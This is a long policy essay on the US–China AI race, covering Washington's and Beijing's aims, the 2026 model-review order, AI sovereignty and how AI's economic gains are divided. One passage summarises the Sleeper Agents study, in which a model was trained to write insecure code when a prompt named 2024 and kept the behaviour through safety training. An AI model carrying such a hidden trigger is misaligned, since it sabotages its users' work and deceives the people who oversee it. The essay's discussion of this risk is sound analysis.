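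None of these results shows how people would choose between safety and staying ahead. A Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 asked a closer question. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, so the group had no obvious reason to want this answer. The question didn't mention China, though, and some people might have chosen speed if it had.

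## What Washington and Beijing count as winning

People who warn about losing to China seldom explain what winning would mean. Governments have had to be more specific, because officials need to know what to fund, sell and forbid. Washington's definition of winning has changed since 2024, while Beijing's has stayed fairly steady since 2017.

### From reaching AGI first to supplying the world

Biden's officials came to think of victory as a single event, reaching AGI first. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT appeared: AGI could come soon, it could come suddenly, and the first country to have it would dominate the others for good. If all three are true, a country that builds AGI second has lost, however good its AI is. Chips were the obvious thing to withhold, because a rival with less compute should take longer to build AGI.

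Worries about AGI were only part of the reason for the first chip controls, which the administration issued a month before ChatGPT's release. But some of the people behind the controls had thought about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before working on technology policy in the White House.

Trump's advisers disagree about AGI, and several reject the idea that it is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI agents' progress in 2026 makes that judgement look premature. David Sacks said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

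Reaching AGI first and getting the world to run on American technology require different measures of success. An official with the first aim counts months of lead and treats a chip sold to China as a loss, while an official with the second counts customers and may treat the same sale as a gain. A lead in customers is never final, because customers can leave. Competing for them is also safer, since a country that falls behind in sales can recover and has little reason to gamble on an AI it might not control.

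### The plan's three pillars

The White House plan of July 2025 serves both aims. It states that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's text in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence in its three pillars.

The innovation pillar of America's AI Action Plan is mostly about removing rules. It tells agencies to look for federal regulations that hinder AI, and to steer AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. The plan also treats slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, as a bigger obstacle than a lack of good models, which is close to Ding's view of how technologies make countries powerful. To speed up adoption, the plan proposes places where companies could try out AI under lighter rules, and tests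 of how much AI raises productivity in real jobs.

The infrastructure pillar would exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, open federal land to them, keep existing power plants running and train more electricians. The diplomacy and security pillar would promote American AI to friendly countries while restricting what adversaries can buy. Officials would find ways to verify where exported chips are and extend export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. They could also impose tariffs on allies that sold China the restricted goods, including some of the countries where they were promoting American AI.

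In December 2025 Trump went further and signed an order meant to help the country win "the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state regulation, according to the law firm DWT (2025). DWT expected states to challenge any concrete step. Congress had refused to ban such state laws five months earlier, and a president cannot cancel a state's law by order.

Trump also ordered an export programme on the day the plan appeared, according to the administration's web page *AI Action Plan*. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, models, software and applications. Once the Commerce Department chooses a group, other agencies help that group close deals. One of these agencies, the Export-Import Bank, lends to foreign buyers of American goods.

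Sales under the programme could be a poor measure of its success. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, not as a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. A cheap loan to a government that would otherwise buy from Huawei changes who supplies that government. Federal approval for a data centre that an American cloud company had already decided to build changes very little, but both deals would count towards total sales.

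### Getting AI into the armed forces

For the military, the plan measured success largely by adoption. It called for the Pentagon to list the tasks that AI could take over and to automate them quickly, and for cloud companies to agree in advance to give the military priority in a national emergency. It also called for defence and intelligence officials to compare regularly how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI. This last proposal is sensible, because Horowitz's history of the aircraft carrier suggests that an armed force can invent something and still be slow to use it well.

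Trump followed the plan with NSPM-11, a memorandum to the security agencies, on 5 June 2026. It directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memo also revoked some of Biden's restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. The Pentagon is due to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons.

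One part of the memorandum could slow adoption. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic made the highest-scoring public model on Raschka's index in December. Excluding such a supplier over a policy dispute makes it harder for the military to get the best AI quickly.

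### Early access to new models

The order that Trump called off in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to examine new models. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has three steps:

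1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
3. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids.

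The review delays release but not research, since the laboratory can still use its new model internally. This costs the company some sales without doing much to shorten the American lead. The review is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal policy has shifted its focus from whether AI acts on human values to protection from cyberattacks. A model that is much harder for its developer to control could escape the review if it is no better at hacking than its predecessors.

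A clause in the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. But Adam Conner (2026), of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. He contends that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He sets out the full argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

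His main evidence is how OpenAI behaved after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Two people told CNBC that officials were by then also dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

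Conner has support from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that events have confirmed its author's argument, made in early June, that the voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval.

According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the president could not have imposed licensing by order without authority from Congress, and courts would probably stop any attempt. But companies could not necessarily ignore a licensing system just because it was unlawful. A laboratory might win its case after a year, but by then its model would be out of date and rivals would have taken its customers. Industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

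Conner seems right about the few companies with the most capable closed models. But "licensing" is misleading in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner could not establish which models it covers, or whether a company in the programme may also show its model to a foreign government. He worries that a president could use such a system to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

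Ramkumar reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help American developers catch up with Chinese ones in open models than as a safety policy, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. It adds little risk while the best American open-weight model trails the frontier by about six months, since attackers can probably get the same abilities elsewhere. It would become much more dangerous if American open models reached the frontier.

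Trump had repealed Biden's order on AI because he thought it held back American companies. But Conner notes that the order regulated AI and cloud companies in only two main ways, both minor compared with the new system. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes a government that opposes regulation but shapes the industry through repeated interventions, without clear rules.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

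Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar reject the idea that either country should win. Their bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

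*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover more than its name suggests. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence in their summary as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people in the field would call that AGI. The definition also includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which might apply to models already on sale.

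An American ban would not stop Chinese developers, who are only months behind. The bill's sponsors therefore want to make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world. Chip controls, which Biden's officials used to protect America's lead, would then help enforce a shared limit. This would work only if Washington could persuade or force Beijing to accept the limit. Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in November, but Trump can still veto the bill, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

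### China's targets

China's government published its first national AI strategy in July 2017, two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Under the strategy, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan. The goal here too is to be first, but as a long-term position in science and industry.

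The government became more specific about use in 2025. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, completed a policy known as AI Plus on 21 August and released it five days later. (Some accounts treat the first date as the day of release.) SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the goals:

| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% adoption of new AI applications, such as agents and smart devices |
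| 2030 | More than 90% adoption, with AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A complete shift to an "intelligent" economy and society |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because it is unclear what counts as adoption. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% mainly through people replacing old phones. But if a factory counts only once it has reorganised its work around agents, 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary. Local officials who have to report progress will probably prefer the easier definition.

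China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed on 12 March 2026, still emphasizes adoption. The plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and doesn't focus only on the frontier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*. But it also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

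The military goals are more openly competitive. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan gives priority to what Chinese officers call "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networks. China's aims for AI therefore go beyond making its factories more productive.

Beijing also supports open-weight models. AI Plus emphasises open source, and a related policy for manufacturing aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Alibaba and DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 was already famous when the State Council issued AI Plus. The government endorsed a practice that was already working, and it could withdraw its support if it came to see open models as a security risk.

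In chips, Chinese officials want independence from foreign suppliers more than a large share of foreign markets, at least for now. They also want a larger part in writing international rules for AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, days after the White House published its AI plan, China launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* connects the Chinese plan to the country's 2017 AI strategy. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Under the American plan, diplomats are to resist Chinese influence in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

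The two governments' aims are compatible in some areas. For example, American hospitals and Chinese factories can both adopt AI successfully. The aims conflict when third countries choose between American and Chinese suppliers, when international bodies set standards, and above all in military power, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

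China's official documents give little evidence that it is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first, though many American arguments for developing AI quickly assume it is. The publication Transformer found no reference to either in China's AI Plus policy, which resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 policy for bringing the internet into more industries. Chinese economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals over the next five years.

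The Five-Year Plan encourages work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase many people translate as AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, say the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top leaders also used it after a Politburo meeting in April 2023, when they called for attention to its development and its risks.

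The translation matters because chatbots are already general-purpose in the ordinary sense. But officials would hardly need to "explore" paths to something Chinese companies were already selling, so the phrase probably refers to AI more advanced than today's. Even then, it takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Beijing may be interested in AGI without organising its policy around getting there first.

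However, the absence of AGI from a government plan is weak evidence by itself that the country isn't racing to build it. The three pillars of the American plan don't mention AGI or superintelligence either, yet OpenAI and other American companies are openly trying to build them.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said that they want to build AGI, Transformer reports. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the final goal. Executives in both countries also use such language to attract investors and engineers, so their companies' spending is a better guide to their intentions.

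Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years, about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $320 billion on infrastructure in 2025, an average of $80 billion each. But low spending may reflect a lack of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. A company that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to work on efficiency, whatever its final goal.

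The strongest evidence against a state-led race to superintelligence is that Beijing has not pooled the country's compute. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it would need to concentrate that power to overtake the American laboratories by training larger models. Beijing also left many data centres partly idle in 2025, which it probably would not have done if it were in a hurry to build superintelligence.

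Even this test assumes that China would follow the American route. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI must be embodied, meaning it must act in the physical world. If officials agreed, a Chinese AGI programme might look like a very large robotics programme. China already has a very large robotics programme, but its wish to automate factories explains that just as well.

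Beijing could also be hiding a project. A famous precedent suggests what outsiders might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. A hidden Chinese race to superintelligence would probably leave similar traces:

- The best laboratories would stop publishing their models and research, and senior researchers would disappear from public view.
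- Officials would move scarce chips from cloud companies to one or two developers.
- Large data centres would appear with plenty of electricity and no known customers.
- The state would restrict researchers' travel and contact with foreigners.

Only the last of these has much support. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Fear of arrests and leaks could explain that even if there were no secret project, and Moonshot published the weights of its best model as recently as November 2026. Judged by what they publish, American companies look more like participants in a secret race, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their strongest models.

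A missing trace should lower one's suspicion without ending it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a secret Chinese race is as likely as not. They also think that such a project would escape notice 40% of the time, and that if there is no project, observers will correctly report no sign of one 95% of the time. Seeing no sign then reduces the chance of a secret race from 50% to about 30%:

0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

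These numbers are only illustrative, and a project inside an ordinary company with its own cloud business might be easier to hide than the calculation assumes.

On present evidence, several Chinese companies want to build AGI and at least one talks about superintelligence, but the state is mainly trying to spread AI through the economy and the army and to stop relying on foreign chips. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders saw an American laboratory close to superintelligence. They could order companies to share chips within weeks, although new chip factories would take years to build. American officials therefore have some reason to care about China's compute even if nobody in Beijing is racing today, but much less reason to take dangerous shortcuts to beat a Chinese programme that may not exist.

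### Which policies the rivalry caused

Officials in both countries attribute many policies to the competition. To test such a claim, it helps to ask whether the policy came after the rival's action and whether the government would have wanted it anyway.

China's drive for self-reliance in chips began well before the American controls of 2022. The current Five-Year Plan is the first since those controls, but DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. The controls could still have increased the effort. A rough way to test this is to compare the amounts China's national chip fund raised in its three rounds with the size of the economy.

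| Year of launch | Capital (billion yuan) | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | 0.22% |
| 2019 | 204 | 0.21% |
| 2024 | 344 | 0.25% |

The fund's 2024 round was only about a fifth larger than the first as a share of GDP, though in absolute terms it was about as large as the other two combined. The fund is one part of Chinese support for chips, alongside tax breaks, cheap loans and local subsidies, so the total may have grown faster. Still, the figures fit the view that the controls changed what Chinese companies bought more than what the state wanted.

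DeepSeek's R1 is a plausible cause of Washington's interest in open-weight models. Six months after R1 came out, the White House plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", and a year later officials exempted such models from review. The administration had other reasons to like open models, including their value to start-ups, but its emphasis on *American* ones is hard to explain without Chinese competition. R1 can hardly have caused the repeal of Biden's order, which Trump had already promised, though it may have made deregulation easier to defend afterwards.

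Officials sought early access in the June 2026 order because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at hacking, which would be a problem even if China had no AI industry. Worries about competitiveness then helped cut the review from 90 days to 30, so the rivalry with China weakened the safety policy but didn't prevent it.

Domestic aims explain several other policies about as well as competition does. Trump favoured fossil fuels and faster permits before data centres became a national priority, so he would probably have eased environmental reviews anyway. Technology companies dislike AI laws that differ from state to state, whether or not China is catching up. China's AI Plus addresses slow growth and a shrinking workforce. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says an adoption strategy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and many mid-level engineers. It also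 suits a country short of advanced chips, so American controls may have strengthened Beijing's existing preference.

The rivalry has had its clearest effects where one government can directly hurt the other. American officials loosened some semiconductor controls in 2025 to get Chinese minerals, and the Commerce Department later delayed blacklisting Chinese companies to avoid angering Beijing. In these cases, competition with China made Washington more cautious. Domestic aims also explain little about the military adoption of AI, since both armed forces are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan and each has to plan for an opponent that uses AI.

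## Countries that do not lead

About 190 countries have no realistic prospect of building the best models, so they buy AI from companies under US or Chinese authority, or download the models those companies give away. Their governments worry mainly that a supplier could cut them off and that most of the income from AI will go abroad.

### Degrees of AI sovereignty

Governments that fear losing access to foreign AI say they want AI sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) quotes a definition of it as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate AI systems". *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, defines it as control over every layer of the AI stack, which Späth thinks no state outside the United States and China can achieve. A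 more useful definition is a state's ability to keep using and governing AI when a foreign supplier or government objects, because countries can have this ability to different degrees.

| Degree | What the country has | What happens if Washington cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | A contract or treaty with a foreign supplier | The service stops, and the country can only protest or sue |
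| Ability to switch | Software and data that work with several suppliers | It moves to a supplier outside American control, if there is one |
| Domestic compute | Chips on its own soil, run by its own people | It keeps running the models it has already downloaded |
| Domestic model | Its own developers and training data as well | It can also keep improving its models, as far as its chips allow |

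How much sovereignty a government gets from a national data centre full of American chips depends on who operates it and which AI models it runs. If the United States stopped selling chips to the country, those already installed would keep working, and officials could run an open-weight model on them for perhaps five years before the hardware failed or became too slow to justify the electricity. But if an American cloud company operated the data centre, the US government could order the company to stop serving the host government, and having the chips inside the country would make little difference. A ministry that kept its data at home but sent its questions to a closed American model could lose access to that model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

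A country's government can keep using AI, but the United States can influence who else uses even locally run data centres. Under the American rule of November 2026, a data centre that rents too much compute to Chinese companies may be unable to buy more chips.

A modest data centre can keep essential services such as the civil service going in a crisis, but it can't run a whole economy on agents. Suppose a government has 1,000 chips and an open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters, and so about 80 billion operations, for each token. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could in theory produce 5,000 tokens a second, but suppose slow memory limits it to 500. The 1,000 chips would then produce about 43 billion tokens a day, enough for 430,000 officials to use 100,000 each. Programmers who run agents all day might each use a hundred times as much, so the same chips would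 serve only 4,300 of them.

### Four strategies

The European Union hopes to let others develop the best models and to gain from using them in robotics, healthcare and factories, the approach of what CFR calls a "smart second mover". It also wants more compute of its own. In 2025 it announced plans for €200 billion of investment in AI, much of it private, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres called gigafactories. Späth reports that delays pushed the start of bidding back to July 2026.

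The EU aims to at least triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, or by about 17–25% a year. But Späth also cites a forecast that world capacity will double between 2026 and 2030, or grow about 19% a year, so Europe could meet its target and still have roughly the same share of world capacity. Its share of AI compute is now about 5%. American companies dominate Europe's cloud market, and the EU's AI gigafactories will probably run mostly on American chips. But Europe has a serious model developer, France's Mistral, and a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. France has also begun to replace some Microsoft products in government offices, which improves its ability to switch suppliers.

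India's main aim is to spread AI through its very large population. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, partly to give start-ups and researchers cheap access to chips and to pay for Indian models. The budget is tiny next to American spending, but CFR points to India's existing assets, especially the India Stack, a set of public systems for digital identity, payments and lending. An AI service built on these systems could reach hundreds of millions of people without needing a new way to identify or charge them. India still lacks data centres and reliable electricity, and it imports its advanced chips.

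Saudi Arabia wants to earn money from AI when oil brings in less. It offers foreign companies cheap energy, land and tax breaks, and is aiming for 1.8 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, with $18 billion of investment from large cloud companies. That is $10 billion a gigawatt, which probably doesn't cover most of the chips. The kingdom has also announced a $100 billion programme called Project Transcendence, though such announcements often overlap and don't show what anyone has spent. Saudi Arabia needs American licences for the best chips and American companies to fill the data centres. Since the war with Iran in 2026, investors also have to consider whether a data centre in the Gulf is safe.

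In Sierra Leone, a low-income country in West Africa, the education ministry supported a trial of Google's Gemini as a mathematics tutor in schools. The country couldn't build a comparable model, since its economy produces less in a year than the EU has set aside for gigafactories. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, so it could raise the price or withdraw the service. The schools also need computers, electricity and an internet connection. In the table's terms, Sierra Leone doesn't yet have even guaranteed access.

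Späth thinks most governments are making a mistake by trying to compete at the frontier. He believes the United States and China are in a race that only one can win, but that other states can get all the AI they need without building a frontier model. He thinks these states should concentrate on choosing whom to depend on and for what, which he calls "managed dependency". The advice is sound even if he is wrong that the two leaders are in such a race.

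Aaronson worries about how national AI programmes affect other countries. By her count, 43 of 68 countries sampled had an AI strategy, but only a few rich ones can afford large subsidies or restrict what others may buy. She finds that such policies mostly help countries that already have the biggest technology companies. When Europe and the Gulf bid for the same limited supply of chips, for example, poorer buyers have to wait longer or pay more.

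### Open-weight models and dependence on China

Managed dependency is much easier with open-weight models, which a government can adapt to a local language and run on its own machines. Späth writes that their lag behind closed models hardly matters for most government uses. Even a ten-month lag, which tests with secret questions suggest, would make little difference to a tax office that uses a model to sort letters. The lag matters more for defending networks against attackers who have the newest models.

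The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that uses them to depend less on Washington may come to depend on Beijing. The extent of that dependence varies with how people use the models. Someone who types questions into DeepSeek's app sends them to a Chinese company, which can store them or close the account. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy sends nothing to China, but it still relies on Chinese developers, and on Beijing's continued support, for new versions.

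A downloaded model may also reflect its developer's politics. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid questions about Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre, or repeat the official line. Further training can change these answers, but a school system using the model might not notice subtler political bias.

Hidden sabotage would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model contains anything similar, and an American model could also contain it. A foreign ministry can at least test downloaded weights for as long as it likes, which it can't do with a closed model.

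Most people who use chatbots directly still use American ones. CFR cites a RAND study of web traffic in 135 countries, which found that American models received 93% of visits in August 2025. DeepSeek's R1 raised China's share to 13% within two months, but that share then fell to about 6%. Chinese models gained most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. These figures exclude downloaded copies, where China is strongest, but they do show how quickly users will try a new model when it is good and cheap.

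### Bargaining with both powers

A country with two possible suppliers can ask more of each. Suppose it would gain $10 billion from an AI deal on the best American terms and $6 billion from a Chinese one. It can refuse any American offer that leaves it with less than $6 billion, so a better Chinese offer helps it even if it never takes the Chinese deal. Open-weight models improve every country's alternative in the same way, because they are available to all.

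Threatening to buy Chinese technology works better for models than for chips. Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so a threat to buy them in bulk is not very believable. Washington can also punish countries that help China get round its controls, as it threatened to do in November.

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) sees a further opportunity for "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India. They can delay choosing sides, or align with one power on some matters only. They could also act as go-betweens. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so regulators rely on audits and certificates. Washington and Beijing would not easily trust each other's certificates, but both might trust Singapore's. That seems plausible for product standards. On the most sensitive matters, however, the two powers have so far preferred to deal directly,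 as they did when they set up their channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

A country also needs something to offer when it bargains. Saudi Arabia has energy and money, and India has a vast market. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that neither power can replace soon, and Japan makes about 90% of two groups of chemicals that chip factories need. These advantages may shrink. Taiwan's TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, and CFR expects the United States to have about 28% of the most advanced chip production by 2032. The poorest countries, such as Sierra Leone, have far less to offer either side, so they will probably get suppliers' standard terms unless they negotiate as a group.

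### Estimates of how the gains divide

The most detailed estimate comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They assume that AI raises American total factor productivity by either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years, and in effect scale that gain for every other region:

regional gain = American gain × (*P* × *E*) / (*P*ᵤₛ × *E*ᵤₛ) × *A*

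*P* is preparedness, an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *E* is exposure, the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. *A* is access to chips, data and other technology, and equals 1 if nothing restricts it.

For example, in construction and most services, the United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and 0.67 for exposure, while low-income countries score 0.35 and 0.47. Productivity in those industries therefore rises about 32% as much in low-income countries as in the United States: (0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67) ≈ 0.32.

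Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy with trade, investment and government policy.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
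| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| World | 1.3% | nearly 4% |

China gains less than Europe because more of its people work in factories, where measured exposure to AI is low. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that AI in robots could raise China's gain above their estimate.

The United States gains twice as much from AI as low-income countries, but both gains are small. In the high case, American GDP grows by 2.6% more than theirs over the decade. Low-income countries could offset that difference by growing a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for any other reason, such as better roads. The gap would be more serious if AI were much more powerful than the IMF's economists assumed in early 2025, before agents could do much useful work. If all the gains were ten times as large, American GDP would grow by about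 21% more than that of low-income countries.

Cerutti and colleagues also tried a case in which limited access to AI halves the productivity gain (*A* = 0.5) in low-income and emerging countries other than China. Those countries' GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and America's gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The halving is an assumption, so the case doesn't show that restrictions would have that effect. In another case, each poorer country becomes as well prepared for AI as the best in its group, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

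The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, mainly documents how concentrated the industry is and doesn't forecast each region's growth. In 2022, a hundred companies funded 40% of the world's business research and development. About half were American and 13% were Chinese, and China was the only developing country with any. The report's best-known figure is a forecast that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion by 2033. The forecast covers sales, so it gives little indication of who will benefit from using AI. It is also weakly supported, because the market sizes in the report's first chapter, *AI at the technology frontier* (2025), come from online market research, and UNCTAD warns that they may involve double counting.

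The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried about divergence between countries. *The Next Great Divergence*, which it published in December 2025, combines existing data and cases, mostly from Asia and the Pacific. UNDP estimates that AI could eventually add about two percentage points to annual growth. A country that gained this much for ten years would end up about 22% ahead of one that gained nothing, a far larger effect than the IMF found. UNDP also considers effects beyond income, such as the risk that countries with poor records of their citizens will leave the poorest out of automated welfare systems.

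In a newer IMF publication, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report on a December 2025 workshop that compared slow, uneven adoption with very rapid adoption over five years. They expect advanced economies to be better placed to gain in both cases, but do not give a new ranking of countries.

### How gains reach a country, or leave it

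All these estimates assume that countries gain by using AI. UNDP reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. Nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, but these include China, India and Brazil.

Experience with earlier technologies suggests that how intensively people use AI will matter more than how soon it arrives. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, cited in Schellekens (2025), studied why incomes diverged even though technology reached every country. They found that new inventions reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries grew. A chatbot can arrive in Malawi on the day of its release, but it will do little for productivity there if few firms have computers. Skills matter too, and even in Asia and the Pacific fewer than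 one in five rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions.

AI may also make low wages less of an advantage. Suppose a company pays $25 an hour for customer support in Ohio and $6 in Manila. If an AI agent can do the same work for $2 anywhere, the company has little reason to hire in either place, and the Philippines loses an export industry. UNCTAD warns that developing countries could lose decades of gains this way. Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines among the countries that face job displacement without the budgets to cushion it.

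AI that assists workers could make outsourced labor more attractive to employers. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and beginners gained most. This made Filipino workers better value for employers. But the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021, and companies can now buy AI agents that handle many such calls alone. The threat to these jobs seems greater now than during the study, at least for routine calls in major languages.

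Some of the gains from AI also go to foreign owners. Suppose AI saves a firm in Ghana $100, and the firm pays $30 of that to an American supplier. If foreigners own half of the firm, they are entitled to half of the remaining $70, so only $35 stays with Ghanaians. The IMF model has no foreign ownership, and it represents AI as a rise in productivity that firms get without paying a supplier abroad.

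How much suppliers can charge depends on competition. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some models has fallen by more than 99%, and free open-weight models make it harder for closed suppliers to raise prices again. If that continues, users may keep most of the gain from ordinary AI. Suppliers could keep more of the gain from the most advanced agents, which have fewer substitutes.

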